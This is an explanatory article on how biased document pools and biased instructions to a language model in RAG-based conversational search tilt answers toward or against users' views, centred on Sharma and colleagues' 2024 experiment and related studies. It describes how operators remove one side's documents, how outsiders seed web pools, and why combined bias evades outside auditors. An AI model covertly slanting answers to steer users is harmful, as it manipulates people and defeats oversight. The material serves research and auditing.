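# How biased retrieval and biased answer-writing can steer AI conversational search toward or away from a user's views

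## How conversational search produces an answer, and where an opinion can enter

In conversational search, people ask questions in a dialogue and read written answers instead of a list of links. Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search and Google's Gemini all offer it. Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and a language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from them.

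For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the design mainly affects cost and accuracy. For a contested question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, it also affects which arguments the user reads. Each document may support the proposition, oppose it or stay neutral. Whoever controls the documents or the generator's instructions can tilt the answers toward one stance. If they know what a user thinks, they can also tilt the answers toward or against that user's view. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built a search system that did this so they could study its effect on people.

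### From the question to a ranked list

Suppose a user types "Should the US government provide universal health care?" The system can retrieve only from its document pool, which may be the open web, an encyclopedia or a few dozen chosen articles. Typically the operator has already cut the documents into short passages and run each one through an embedder, a model that turns text into a long list of numbers (an embedding) so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Older embedders commonly produce 768 numbers per passage, and some larger ones 4,096. The embedder converts the question in the same way. The retriever then scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, often by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

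similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The retriever sorts the passages by score to produce the ranked list. Some retrievers match words instead of embeddings, and BM25 is the standard method for doing this.

The pool is the most obvious place for a stance to enter. If it holds twenty articles against universal health care and two in favour, even an accurate retriever and a faithful generator will produce an answer that leans against it. But a balanced pool does not guarantee balance in the retrieved passages. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,200 debate and survey questions and checked whether a retriever's top five passages covered every listed position on each, usually one for and one against. The best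 combination of retriever and pool did so for about 40% of the questions. That pool, a large snapshot of the web, usually contained every position, since the combined top 100 passages from several retrievers covered them all for 89% of the questions. The figure for Wikipedia was 63%, so that pool lacked one side fairly often. When the top five passages held only one side of a two-sided question, it was more often the supporting side.

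These percentages are approximate. A language model judged whether each passage contained a position, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of test cases, compared with 72% for random guessing.

The wording of the question also affects which passages are retrieved. When Chen and Choi searched Wikipedia using a statement of one side as the query, every retriever they compared returned passages that leaned more toward that side. So "Why is universal health care a bad idea?" will tend to retrieve different passages from the same pool than a question that presumes it is a good idea.

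Users sometimes word their questions this way. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy and crime rates, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. The direction of the term correlated with the prior belief on all six topics, but weakly (between 0.13 and 0.24). Only 9% to 34% of the terms, depending on the topic, leaned one way. Few people seem to do it deliberately. In a companion study on the health effects of foods, 8% reported choosing a term to confirm what they believed.

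### From the ranked list to the written answer

The generator usually receives only the top few passages, and the rule that selects them can also introduce a stance. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, distinguish between a page of search results that includes both sides but ranks one higher, and a page whose top results all come from one side. A reader can still scroll down a page of links to find the lower-ranked side, but in a RAG system the cut-off turns the first kind of bias into the second. If five supporting passages rank above five opposing ones and the system passes on only the top five, the generator receives no opposing passages.

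One remedy is to re-rank for diversity. The best-known method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those it has already picked. At each step it takes the passage with the highest value of

λ × (relevance to the question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any passage already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. Say λ is 0.75 and the system has already picked a passage praising universal coverage. A second passage making the same case has relevance 0.88 and similarity 0.95 to the first, so it scores 0.42. A passage about tax costs has relevance 0.80 and similarity 0.40, scores 0.50, and goes in ahead of it. The weakness is that different text need not mean a different stance. A passage on waiting lists and another on taxes may look unalike and both oppose the policy. Chen and Choi found that re-ranking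 improved coverage of the positions in four of the eight combinations of retriever and pool they tried, and lowered the share of passages containing any relevant position in all eight.

The system next assembles a prompt, the text given to the generator. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the prompt contained the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the operator's instructions. In the neutral version, those instructions were to answer from the passages and take no side. An operator can just as easily instruct the generator to argue against universal health care.

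An instruction to a chatbot can shift users' opinions without naming a side. In one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to give the most relevant and accurate answer; for the rest, it had one to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both versions had the same length limit. People who got the balanced version afterwards had a more favourable view of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 versus 3.40 on the rating scale), and the two groups found the answers about equally useful and relevant. The chatbot used no retrieved documents, so this is a fairly clean test of the instruction alone.

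The generator also has a leaning of its own, acquired in training. How much this affects an answer depends on how far the system relies on retrieved pages, which varies widely between products. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through five AI search products in September 2025. Perplexity's Sonar retrieved an average of 14 pages per query, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, retrieved 9. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could decide whether to search, averaged less than one. It answered most questions from what it had learned in training, so the choice of documents could not have corrected a leaning in those answers.

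Chance also affects the answer. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allow a yes, no or mixed answer and repeated them five minutes later, with randomness set to its minimum wherever the product allowed it. Between 9% and 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the product. An auditor therefore needs many answers to judge how a system leans on a topic such as universal health care.

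The user then asks a follow-up question, which reflects the answer they have just read. The system usually adds the earlier exchange to the prompt as well. If the first answer focused on waiting lists, the second question may well be about them too, and the retriever will fetch passages on that topic. A small initial slant can grow this way even if no component becomes more biased.

### Who introduces the bias, and whether they mean to

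An operator can bias the system deliberately, for example by removing every article that favours universal health care from the pool. Another operator may bias it unintentionally by filling the pool with whatever sources are cheap to license, choosing a retriever for its speed, and never checking which side the answers favour. The answers could look much the same in both cases. The difference matters mostly for detection and repair, because when the bias is unintended, investigators will find no instruction to曲 slant the answers and the operator may not know there is a problem. Deliberate bias probably also has stronger effects. Sharma and colleagues, who biased both the pool and the instructions, caution that unintended bias may have less pronounced effects than they found.

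Outsiders can introduce bias without access to the system. When a product searches the open web, a company or campaign group can publish pages in the hope that the retriever will rank them highly. Sharma and colleagues list targeted influence by political or commercial groups among the dangers of such systems. These products may be more open to this influence than a page of links, because they also draw on lower-ranked pages that few users would open themselves. In the comparison by Kirsten and colleagues, 53% of the websites that AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Outsiders still have less influence than the operator, because they supply only some of the pages and the retriever may not select them.

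### Consonant, neutral and dissonant systems

Which way a system leans on a proposition is a separate matter from whether it agrees with the person using it. A consonant system leans toward the view the user already holds, a dissonant system leans against that view, and a neutral system offers a balanced mixture to everyone. The same supporting bias is consonant for one user and dissonant for another:

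| | System biased in favour of universal health care | System biased against universal health care |
|---|---|---|
| **User supports it** | Consonant | Dissonant |
| **User opposes it** | Dissonant | Consonant |

A propagandist who wants to persuade everyone to support universal health care needs only the left-hand column, which gives supporters a consonant system and opponents a dissonant one. An operator who wants to please everyone needs both columns and must know each user's view to choose the right row. Sharma and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitude to the topic on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint, and the software chose the matching configuration. A commercial product would have to infer the user's view, perhaps from account history or earlier questions. If it guessed wrong, a system meant to agree with the user would argue against them.

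Answers can also lean toward a user's views without any profiling. If users' questions lean toward their beliefs and retrievers return passages that lean the same way, the answers will too, even if the system's operator knows nothing about the users. The weak correlations Leung and Urminsky found suggest that this effect is modest for a single query, but it could be larger over a long dialogue.

### Selective exposure and the dispute over echo chambers

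The worry about consonant systems rests on older research into how people choose information. Selective exposure is the tendency to prefer information that agrees with one's existing view. Confirmation bias is broader and also covers how people interpret and remember what they find. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled decades of studies. Many of these offered participants a set of articles, half supporting their view and half opposing it, and counted which ones they picked. Participants moderately preferred material that agreed with them, by 0.36 standard deviations. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

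The preference was weaker on matters that people did not connect to their values, so one would expect it to be fairly strong on universal health care. It reversed when opposing information served a goal, such as preparing for a debate. In conversational search, the user no longer picks from a set of titles but influences the selection earlier, by wording the question. The system then selects the sources and writes the answer.

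If such preferences or the technology go far enough, the result may be an echo chamber, a closed media space that amplifies agreeable messages and shuts out rebuttal. The activist Eli Pariser coined the related term "filter bubble" for an enclosure that personalised ranking creates without any active choice by the user. Researchers still disagree about how common either is. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, estimates that 6% to 8% of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. It also reports that search engines and social media generally make people's news use slightly more diverse, the opposite of what Pariser predicted. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out to explain why researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist, what causes them and what effects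 they have, and classifies how studies define and measure them.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions and methods. A study of one social network can find tight clusters of like-minded users, but if those users also watch the BBC every evening, they are not in an echo chamber by the Reuters Institute's definition. The sceptics have the stronger case about news consumption as a whole. However, their evidence on search concerns engines that send people to a variety of news outlets, so it only partly applies to a system that reads the outlets for the user.

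### Whether a merged answer widens or narrows what a user sees

Sharma and colleagues point out that conversational search could plausibly steer users either toward or away from their own views. When a generator merges several sources, the user no longer chooses which articles to read, so a supporter of universal health care who would have clicked only on supporting headlines also reads the objections. But people tend to put more of their own opinion into a conversational question than into a few keywords, and the answer reflects that opinion.

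The product comparison by Kirsten and colleagues gives some idea of which effect is larger, at least for content. Using more sources does not by itself give the user a broader answer. The AI products drew on pages far down the rankings, but their answers covered between 71% and 78% of the topics identified for each query, while the titles and snippets of Google's first ten results covered 78%. The ordinary results covered more topics than the AI answers on the queries where the engines agreed least, many of which were vague or ambiguous.

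The AI products preserved disagreement less well than they preserved topics. On questions that allow a yes, a no or a mixed answer, Google's top ten results all took the same position only 16% of the time, while the AI products gave a plain yes or no in 74% of their answers. A single verdict helps the user when a question has a correct answer, as some of these did (one was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre). On universal health care, it would hide a disagreement that was visible in the list of links.

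## A search system built to be biased: mixing documents by stance and instructing the model

Sharma and colleagues built their own search system, instead of using a commercial one, to control what participants read. They presented the study in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and won a Best Paper award. The system's generator, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, is old by now, but several later experiments are easiest to understand as variations on this study.

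### The neutral system

The study's three topics came from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against disputed policies. They were whether the US government should provide universal health care, whether sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement) should receive federal funding, and whether borrowers should be able to eliminate student debt through forgiveness or bankruptcy. Each topic had to be controversial, familiar enough that most participants would already have an opinion, and complicated enough that they could still learn something by searching.

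For each topic, the researchers collected 47 documents from sources they considered trustworthy, including ProCon.org, a US government archive of medical research and a student newspaper at Johns Hopkins University. Two of the researchers rated the documents' stances and agreed that 18 were supporting, 20 opposing and 9 neutral. The system could retrieve only these documents. A small, fixed pool makes the experiment easier to control, because every participant draws on the same material and the researchers know the stance of each document. It is also less realistic, because a product that searches the open web chooses from far more pages, and nobody has labelled their stances.

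The system used Pinecone, a commercial database, to retrieve passages by comparing embeddings, and GPT-4 to write the answers. This version of GPT-4 could take in about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for long passages and several earlier turns of the conversation.

The system had two interfaces. One showed only the written answer, as early versions of ChatGPT did. The other added in-text links to the sources, as Microsoft's Bing Chat did, so participants could open the documents behind a claim.

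For comparison, the authors also built an ordinary search engine over the same 47 documents, which listed each result's title and the first 200 characters of its text. They call the comparison fair because the same query would retrieve the same articles in either system. This is doubtful because the search engine used Double Metaphone, an algorithm that matches words by how they sound, while the conversational system compared meanings. A query about "taxpayer costs" might therefore find an article on public spending in one system and miss it in the other. This problem affects comparisons between conversational and ordinary search, but not those between the neutral and biased conversational systems, which used the same retrieval method.

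### Removing one side and instructing the generator

To bias the system, Sharma and colleagues changed two components, the document pool and the instructions to the generator. The supporting version could retrieve only supporting and neutral documents, and the opposing version only opposing and neutral ones:

| Pool | Supporting | Opposing | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 18 (38%) | 20 (43%) | 9 (19%) | 47 |
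| **Supporting** | 18 (67%) | 0 | 9 (33%) | 27 |
| **Opposing** | 0 | 20 (69%) | 9 (31%) | 29 |

If each supporting document counts as +1, each neutral one as 0 and each opposing one as −1, the average stance is −0.04 in the balanced pool, +0.67 in the supporting pool and −0.69 in the opposing pool. The two biased pools therefore lean about equally far in opposite directions, with the balanced pool almost midway between them.

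Removing one side also raised the share of neutral documents from 19% to about a third. A neutral document may take no position, such as one explaining how a health insurance scheme works, or it may present both sides, as ProCon.org does when it lists the main pros and cons of a policy. The authors report that their neutral documents often expressed balanced views, so participants still met some opposing arguments in the biased versions. For example, the supporting pool on universal health care contained no document that argued against it, but it could well contain one with a section on the objections.

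How much of this material reached the generator depended on the question. As a rough guide, suppose a system drew five documents at random from the supporting pool. The chance of drawing at least one neutral document would be

1 − (18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 × 15/24 × 14/23) ≈ 0.89

or 89%. Retrieval is not random, of course. A question about the benefits of universal health care would mostly retrieve supporting documents. A question about the objections would tend to retrieve the neutral ones, because they discuss objections most directly. A participant who asked for the other side could probably still find some of it.

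The instructions could limit even that, since they influenced what the generator did with the passages it received. The researchers wrote the biased instructions by hand and adjusted them after pilot tests in which a very strong bias made the answers less useful.

The conversational system had 18 versions, one for each combination of three topics, three leanings and two interfaces. To match versions to participants, the software classified a prior attitude of 1 to 3 on the six-point scale as opposing the proposition and 4 to 6 as supporting it. For example, a participant in the consonant group who opposed universal health care was assigned the version with the 29-document opposing pool and the opposing instructions.

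The design matched the direction of people's opinions but not their strength. Within each group, someone who chose 4 got the same system as someone who chose 6, so a "consonant" system could be considerably more one-sided than a mild supporter's own view.

### The two designs missing from the experiment

Since the pool and the instructions can each be neutral or biased, there are four possible designs:

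| | Neutral instructions | Biased instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced pool** | Neither biased: used for the neutral system | Instructions only: not tested |
| **One-sided pool** | Pool only: not tested | Both biased: used for the consonant and dissonant systems |

Sharma and colleagues ran only the first and last of these. Their experiment can therefore show what happens when an operator biases both components, but not how much each one contributes. The combined effect has three parts:

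combined effect = effect of pool alone + effect of instructions alone + interaction

The interaction between the two biases is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. The experiment measured only the combined effect, which is consistent with many combinations of separate effects.

Suppose that biasing both the document pool and the model's instructions raises a measure of one-sidedness by 12 points. The pool might account for all 12, or the instructions might. Each might contribute 4, with another 4 from their interaction. Or each might produce the full 12 on its own, with an interaction of −12 because the second bias adds nothing to the first. This last case is quite plausible, because a model instructed to favour one side can find enough material for it in a balanced pool, and a model given a one-sided pool has little else to draw on. Removing the biased instructions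 but not the biased pool would then make no difference.

Removing one side's documents also shrank the pool by about 40%, so the biased systems had less material to draw on, and some questions may have had no good match left. A control group with a smaller but still balanced pool would have separated the effect of size from the effect of stance.

These gaps are understandable in a first experiment. It tested whether a biased system affects its users at all, and changing both components together gave the best chance of seeing an effect. Testing every combination would have taken seven groups instead of three: one neutral group, plus a consonant and a dissonant group for each of the three biased designs. At the same group size, that would have required about 520 participants instead of 223.

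Others have since tested some of the missing designs. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested all four combinations, but to correct bias and without users. They added extra documents from one side to the pool, then balanced the passages that reached the generator, added an instruction to weigh both sides, did both, or did neither. Balancing the passages accounted for most of the reduction in bias. This suggests that the documents matter more than an instruction to be fair, which may well be weaker than an instruction to take sides.

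Researchers who work with users have paid more attention to the instructions-only design. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people a mock page of search results on a health topic such as raw milk or water fluoridation. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw an AI summary, written by a model that the researchers had instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The model always worked from the same twelve results, so only the instruction differed. However, participants could not ask questions, and they could see the balanced results alongside the summary, whereas in conversational search the user may read only the biased answer.

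*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used biased instructions without any documents. Participants talked aloud with a model about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers instructed the model to maintain one position or the other, or gave it no position. They did not instruct it to persuade, because they wanted to imitate an opinionated chatbot in everyday use. The term "biased instructions" therefore covers several different treatments, and a model told to persuade people might behave quite differently from one told only to maintain a position.

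*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation as the 2024 experiment. The researchers gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in varying order. They biased the page by ranking one side's results first, without removing the other side's, and biased the podcast by instructing the model. They measured attitudes after each step, so they could observe the effect of whichever came first. But the page and podcast always favored the same side, so no participant had a biased page with a neutral podcast or the reverse. None of these experiments tested how a one-sided pool of documents with neutral instructions affects users.

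### Why the components are hard to separate

Even a full set of four groups would not separate the components perfectly, partly because a system with a balanced pool and neutral instructions may still lean. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), researchers gave five language models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same question. The answers amplified right-leaning slanted facts more than centrist ones. Most of these models were small and are now dated, so the direction of the lean may not carry over to current products. But an experimenter needs to measure the lean of a "neutral" system rather than assume it has none.

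Another reason is that instructions can change which documents a system retrieves when a language model writes something before the search. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) studies a fact-checking system in which a model writes an imaginary article about a claim and the retriever then looks for real documents that resemble it. When the researchers slanted the imaginary article, the system retrieved different evidence. Slanting it in the claim's favour also reduced the share of "refuted" verdicts by 4 percentage points.

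In the system that Sharma and colleagues describe, retrieval came before the biased instructions, so the instructions could not affect which documents were retrieved for the first question. They could affect later retrieval, because a biased answer could change how participants worded their follow-up questions. An "instructions only" design therefore isolates the effect of the instructions in the first answer but not across the whole conversation.

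### What each kind of bias can change, and who can introduce or detect it

A one-sided pool of documents limits the facts and arguments available to the generator. If no document mentions waiting lists, a generator that keeps to its sources will not mention them. Yang and colleagues point out that an instruction cannot supply the missing material. A generator may fill the gap from its training, but then it is no longer answering from the documents.

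Instructions affect which points the model includes, their order and emphasis, and the tone of the answer. They can turn a balanced set of passages into an answer that gives the supporting arguments in detail and dismisses the objections in a sentence. But their effect may weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o no document pool and instructed it to argue against each participant's view on one of 50 topics. After debates of at least ten minutes, they had the model rate its position in light of the conversation. The rating had moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, generally toward the participant's view, and by 1.5 points when the model also had personal details about the participant. Newer models may hold an assigned position better. The bias from a one-sided pool should drift less, because the system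 retrieves from the same documents at every turn.

When both retrieval and answer-writing are biased, the document pool excludes most opposing material, and the instructions lead the model to give less prominence to any that remains in the neutral documents.

The biases also look different to an outside auditor, who can usually see the answer and, if the product shows links, the sources. A one-sided pool then shows up as a list of sources that nearly all take the same position. Fact-checking will not reveal it, because every claim may be true. Common tests of whether an answer is faithful to its sources will not reveal it either, since, as Yang and colleagues note, an answer can score well on them while repeating a one-sided set of passages.

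An auditor can't see biased instructions from outside, but by reading the sources can notice when a slanted answer doesn't match a balanced source list. When an operator biases both retrieval and the instructions, this mismatch largely disappears because the answer and sources slant the same way. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to know what the system could have retrieved but didn't. If the interface shows no links, as with one of the two in the 2024 experiment, the auditor has only the wording of the answers.

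Outside evidence is also of little use for identifying causes. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares the sources, summaries and wording that different search systems produced for 11,000 real user queries. It reports large differences between the systems but makes no causal claims. An auditor with inside access would have a much easier job. The instructions are short and easy to read. Assessing the pool requires labelling the stance of each document, which is manageable for 47 documents but expensive for millions.

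The operator of a search system can both choose the mix of documents in the pool and instruct the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's search service can often write the instructions but may have no control over the pool. Yang and colleagues mention that outsiders' documents can enter a pool through web crawling, user uploads and automated data pipelines, but none of these routes gives outsiders access to the operator's instructions.

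Outsiders can usually only add documents, though, while Sharma and colleagues removed them. The difference is large. To make the balanced pool 67% supporting by addition alone, a campaign group would have to add 40 supporting documents to the existing 18:

(18 + 40) / (47 + 40) = 58/87 ≈ 67%

The 20 opposing documents would still make up 23% of the pool, and a user who asked about objections could still retrieve them. A pool with no opposing documents is a realistic model of what an operator could do, but it overstates what an outsider could usually achieve.

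Matching the bias to each user also falls mainly to operators. Instructions are the easier way to do it, since the software can change a sentence in the prompt for each user. Changing the pool requires stance labels so that the system can filter the documents. An operator whose product searches the whole web would therefore more likely build a consonant system with tailored instructions.

### The decision to withhold the instructions

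Sharma and colleagues published the neutral instructions in their supplementary material and described how they built the biased document pools. To prevent misuse, they withheld the instructions that produced the biased answers and share them only for requests they can verify as safe, such as those for scientific, non-commercial work.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, print the instructions for their biased podcasts in their paper, and Xu and colleagues include those for their one-sided summaries in an appendix.

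Withholding the instructions probably gives little protection. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that steering a language model toward an opinion can be extremely easy, and anyone able to build the rest of the system could write their own instructions. The researchers tuned the instructions by hand, and the strength of the bias depended on the exact wording, so readers cannot judge from the paper how forceful the system's arguments were. That makes it harder to compare the effects with those of other experiments, or with the milder bias that a commercial product might have. Researchers who obtain the instructions can examine the strength of the bias themselves.

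But they can no longer rerun the original system. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page includes a June 2024 notice to developers about retiring this type of GPT-4. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, quotes 6 June 2025 as the shutdown date for the exact version. The same instructions might produce a stronger or weaker bias in a newer model, so anyone replicating the study would have to measure how biased the answers are again before testing them on users.

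## The main experiment with users: systems that agree, stay neutral or disagree

Sharma and colleagues used this system in two online experiments. The first compared its neutral version with the ordinary search engine, and the second compared versions that agreed with users (consonant), stayed neutral or disagreed with them (dissonant). The consonant version made users' questions much more one-sided. The dissonant version changed what users wrote in a short essay but had little measurable effect on their questions or opinions.

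### The task and the measures

The researchers recruited fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first rated their attitude to one of the three topics from 1 to 6. They then searched using at least three queries and wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words on a separate page. Afterwards they rated their attitude again and read two articles that had not appeared in the search, one agreeing with their original view and one opposing it. The study took about 20 minutes.

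The main measure was confirmatory querying, which captures how far a person's questions lean toward the view they started with:

confirmatory querying = (queries leaning toward the prior view − queries leaning against it) / all queries × 100%

Suppose a supporter of universal health care types two queries about its benefits, one about its drawbacks and one about how Canada's system works. Their score is (2 − 1) / 4 = 25%. Someone who asks equally often about both sides scores 0%, and someone who asks only about their own side scores 100%.

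Two researchers, who did not know which system each participant had used, independently classified a fifth of the first experiment's 391 queries. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them classified the rest. The measure is coarse for an individual, because a single query can move the score of a three-query session by 33 points. It also does not capture motives, so a supporter who asks about the benefits to check them gets the same score as one looking for arguments for their side.

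There were five other measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitude change** | Second attitude rating minus the first, with the sign reversed for opponents, so that a positive number means a stronger original view | −5 to +2 |
| **Essay arguments** | Percentage of sentences for the prior view minus percentage against it | −100% to +100% |
| **Agreement gap** | Agreement with the consonant article minus agreement with the dissonant one, each rated from 1 to 5 | −4 to +4 |
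| **Trust gap** | The same calculation for trust | −4 to +4 |
| **Extremeness gap** | The same calculation for how extreme each article seems; a negative number means the dissonant article seems more extreme | −4 to +4 |

Sharma and colleagues treat all five as signs of opinion polarization, by which they mean movement further in the direction of one's existing view. Only the first compares the same person before and after the search. The other four were taken at the end of the session, so they can show differences between groups but not change within a person. The attitude measure is also limited because people who start at either end of the scale have no room to become more extreme.

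### Neutral conversational search compared with a list of links

Of the 124 people who started the first experiment, 115 finished it and passed an attention check. The researchers had randomly assigned them to three neutral systems, with 40 using web search, 38 using conversational search without source links and 37 using conversational search with links.

The last column below gives each measure's p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the three systems had identical effects. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

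| Measure | Web search | Conversational, no links | Conversational, with links | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmatory querying** | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 0.01 |
| **Attitude change** | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| **Essay arguments** | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 0.998 |
| **Agreement gap** | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
| **Trust gap** | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| **Extremeness gap** | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | 0.21 |

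People using conversational search asked questions that leaned toward their own view, while web searchers' questions were almost perfectly balanced. The gap between conversational and web search was 0.76 standard deviations without links and 0.60 with them, which is medium to large by psychologists' standards. In everyday terms the gaps are modest. Conversational searchers typed about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means they asked, on average, about half a question more for their own side than for the other.

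The comparison may exaggerate how much more biased people are in a dialogue, because keywords leave less room to express an opinion. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts the typical human web query at two to four words, whereas nearly 80% of the prompts in its data have more than 20. Someone who types "sanctuary cities funding" may be as partisan as someone who writes a full sentence about wasted taxpayers' money, but only the second query looks partisan to a coder. The difference still matters in practice, because the retriever also works only from the words in the query.

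The querying score leaves out clicks, which web searchers also use to choose what to read. They opened an average of 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that did not, so 58% of their clicks on articles with a stance went to their own side. Their near-zero querying score therefore does not rule out selective exposure.

Web queries are not always so balanced either. Leung and Urminsky looked at Google searches between the US presidential election of November 2020 and the inauguration. The more Republican a state's vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than the equivalent phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53).

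The more one-sided questions did not lead to more one-sided essays. In all three groups, the share of sentences for the writer's own view exceeded the share against it by about 35 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems still gave fairly balanced information despite the slanted questions. That is plausible, but each conversational group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. For the conversational version without links, a rough 95% interval for the difference from web search, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 20 points lower to 18 points higher.

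The groups' different reactions to the two new articles are harder to explain. Everyone tended to prefer the article on their own side, but the gap in agreement between the two articles was about one point wider after conversational search than after web search. Perhaps the slanted questions had hardened people's views, as the authors believe. Or perhaps web searchers, who had just opened several full articles from both sides, found another opposing article less objectionable. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that the conversational groups happened to contain more people with strong opinions. The analysis adjusted for prior attitude, but if it used the six-point rating unchanged, the adjustment would have captured which side people were on better than how strongly they felt.

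Press coverage claimed more than these results showed. In The Star's *AI echo chambers* (2024), Ziang Xiao, one of the study's three authors, says that even a chatbot with no built-in bias reflects the leanings of the person asking, so people get "the answers they want to hear". The querying results show how this could happen, but the participants' attitudes hardly changed, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of web searchers.

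### Source links made little difference

In the first experiment, the two conversational groups had nearly the same scores on every measure, although links to sources could in principle counteract the effect by letting users check a claim or find an opposing article. The researchers also found no significant differences between the interfaces in the second experiment, and combined them when comparing the biased systems.

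Participants clicked an average of 0.43 links per session, compared with nearly eight clicks on articles with a stance among web searchers. Part of the difference comes from the designs. Web searchers see only titles and short previews unless they click, while conversational searchers already have an answer and so have less reason to open the links.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the essay was not a high-stakes task. Someone deciding on medical treatment might check more sources. Even so, the biased systems could link only to documents from the biased pool.

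### What agreeing and disagreeing systems did

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited another 148 people and gave 73 of them a consonant system and 75 a dissonant one. The 75 people who had used conversational search in the first experiment served as the neutral group. The procedure and measures were the same.

| Measure | Consonant | Neutral | Dissonant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmatory querying** | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
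| **Attitude change** | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| **Essay arguments** | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| **Agreement gap** | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| **Trust gap** | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| **Extremeness gap** | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 |

The next table gives the paper's p-values for each pair of systems, adjusted for the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't give exact values for some of the larger ones.

| Measure | Consonant vs neutral | Neutral vs dissonant | Consonant vs dissonant |
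|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmatory querying** | below 0.001 | above 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| **Attitude change** | 0.053 | above 0.1 | above 0.1 |
| **Essay arguments** | 0.09 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| **Agreement gap** | 0.04 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| **Trust gap** | 0.094 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| **Extremeness gap** | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The effect on querying is by far the largest. The consonant system raised the score by 27 points over the neutral system, or about one standard deviation. People made between three and four queries each, so this is roughly one extra question for the user's own side per session. The dissonant system lowered the score by only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

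The consonant effect is more striking given that the system's bias could not have influenced participants' first queries, which they typed before reading any answer. If the consonant group's first queries leaned as much as the neutral group's queries did on average, its later queries must have averaged about 53% to produce an overall score of 43%.

The essays followed a different pattern, in which the two biased systems had effects of about equal size in opposite directions. Compared with the neutral group's essays, the consonant group's were 17 points more favourable to the writer's view and the dissonant group's were 19 points less favourable, though both differences fall just short of significance. With about seven sentences per essay, this means people in the consonant group wrote on average three to four more sentences for their side than against it. People in the dissonant group still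 wrote about one more, even after reading answers slanted against their view.

A system can change what people write more easily than what they believe. Participants had to write about the topic right after spending several minutes reading the system's answers, so they used what they had read. A supporter of student debt forgiveness can describe the objections to it without accepting them. The attitude ratings fit this interpretation, since people who used the dissonant system ended up, if anything, very slightly more committed to their original view (by 0.08 points).

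It would be a mistake to conclude that disagreement has no effect at all. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* examines how often psychologists make this error, and its analysis found no significant decline in the error between 2009 and 2021. Rough 95% intervals, again calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, give a better idea of what the experiment can rule out:

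| Measure | Effect of the dissonant system relative to neutral | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmatory querying** | −3 points | −11 to +5 |
| **Attitude change** | +0.08 | −0.14 to +0.30 |
| **Agreement gap** | −0.33 | −0.86 to +0.20 |

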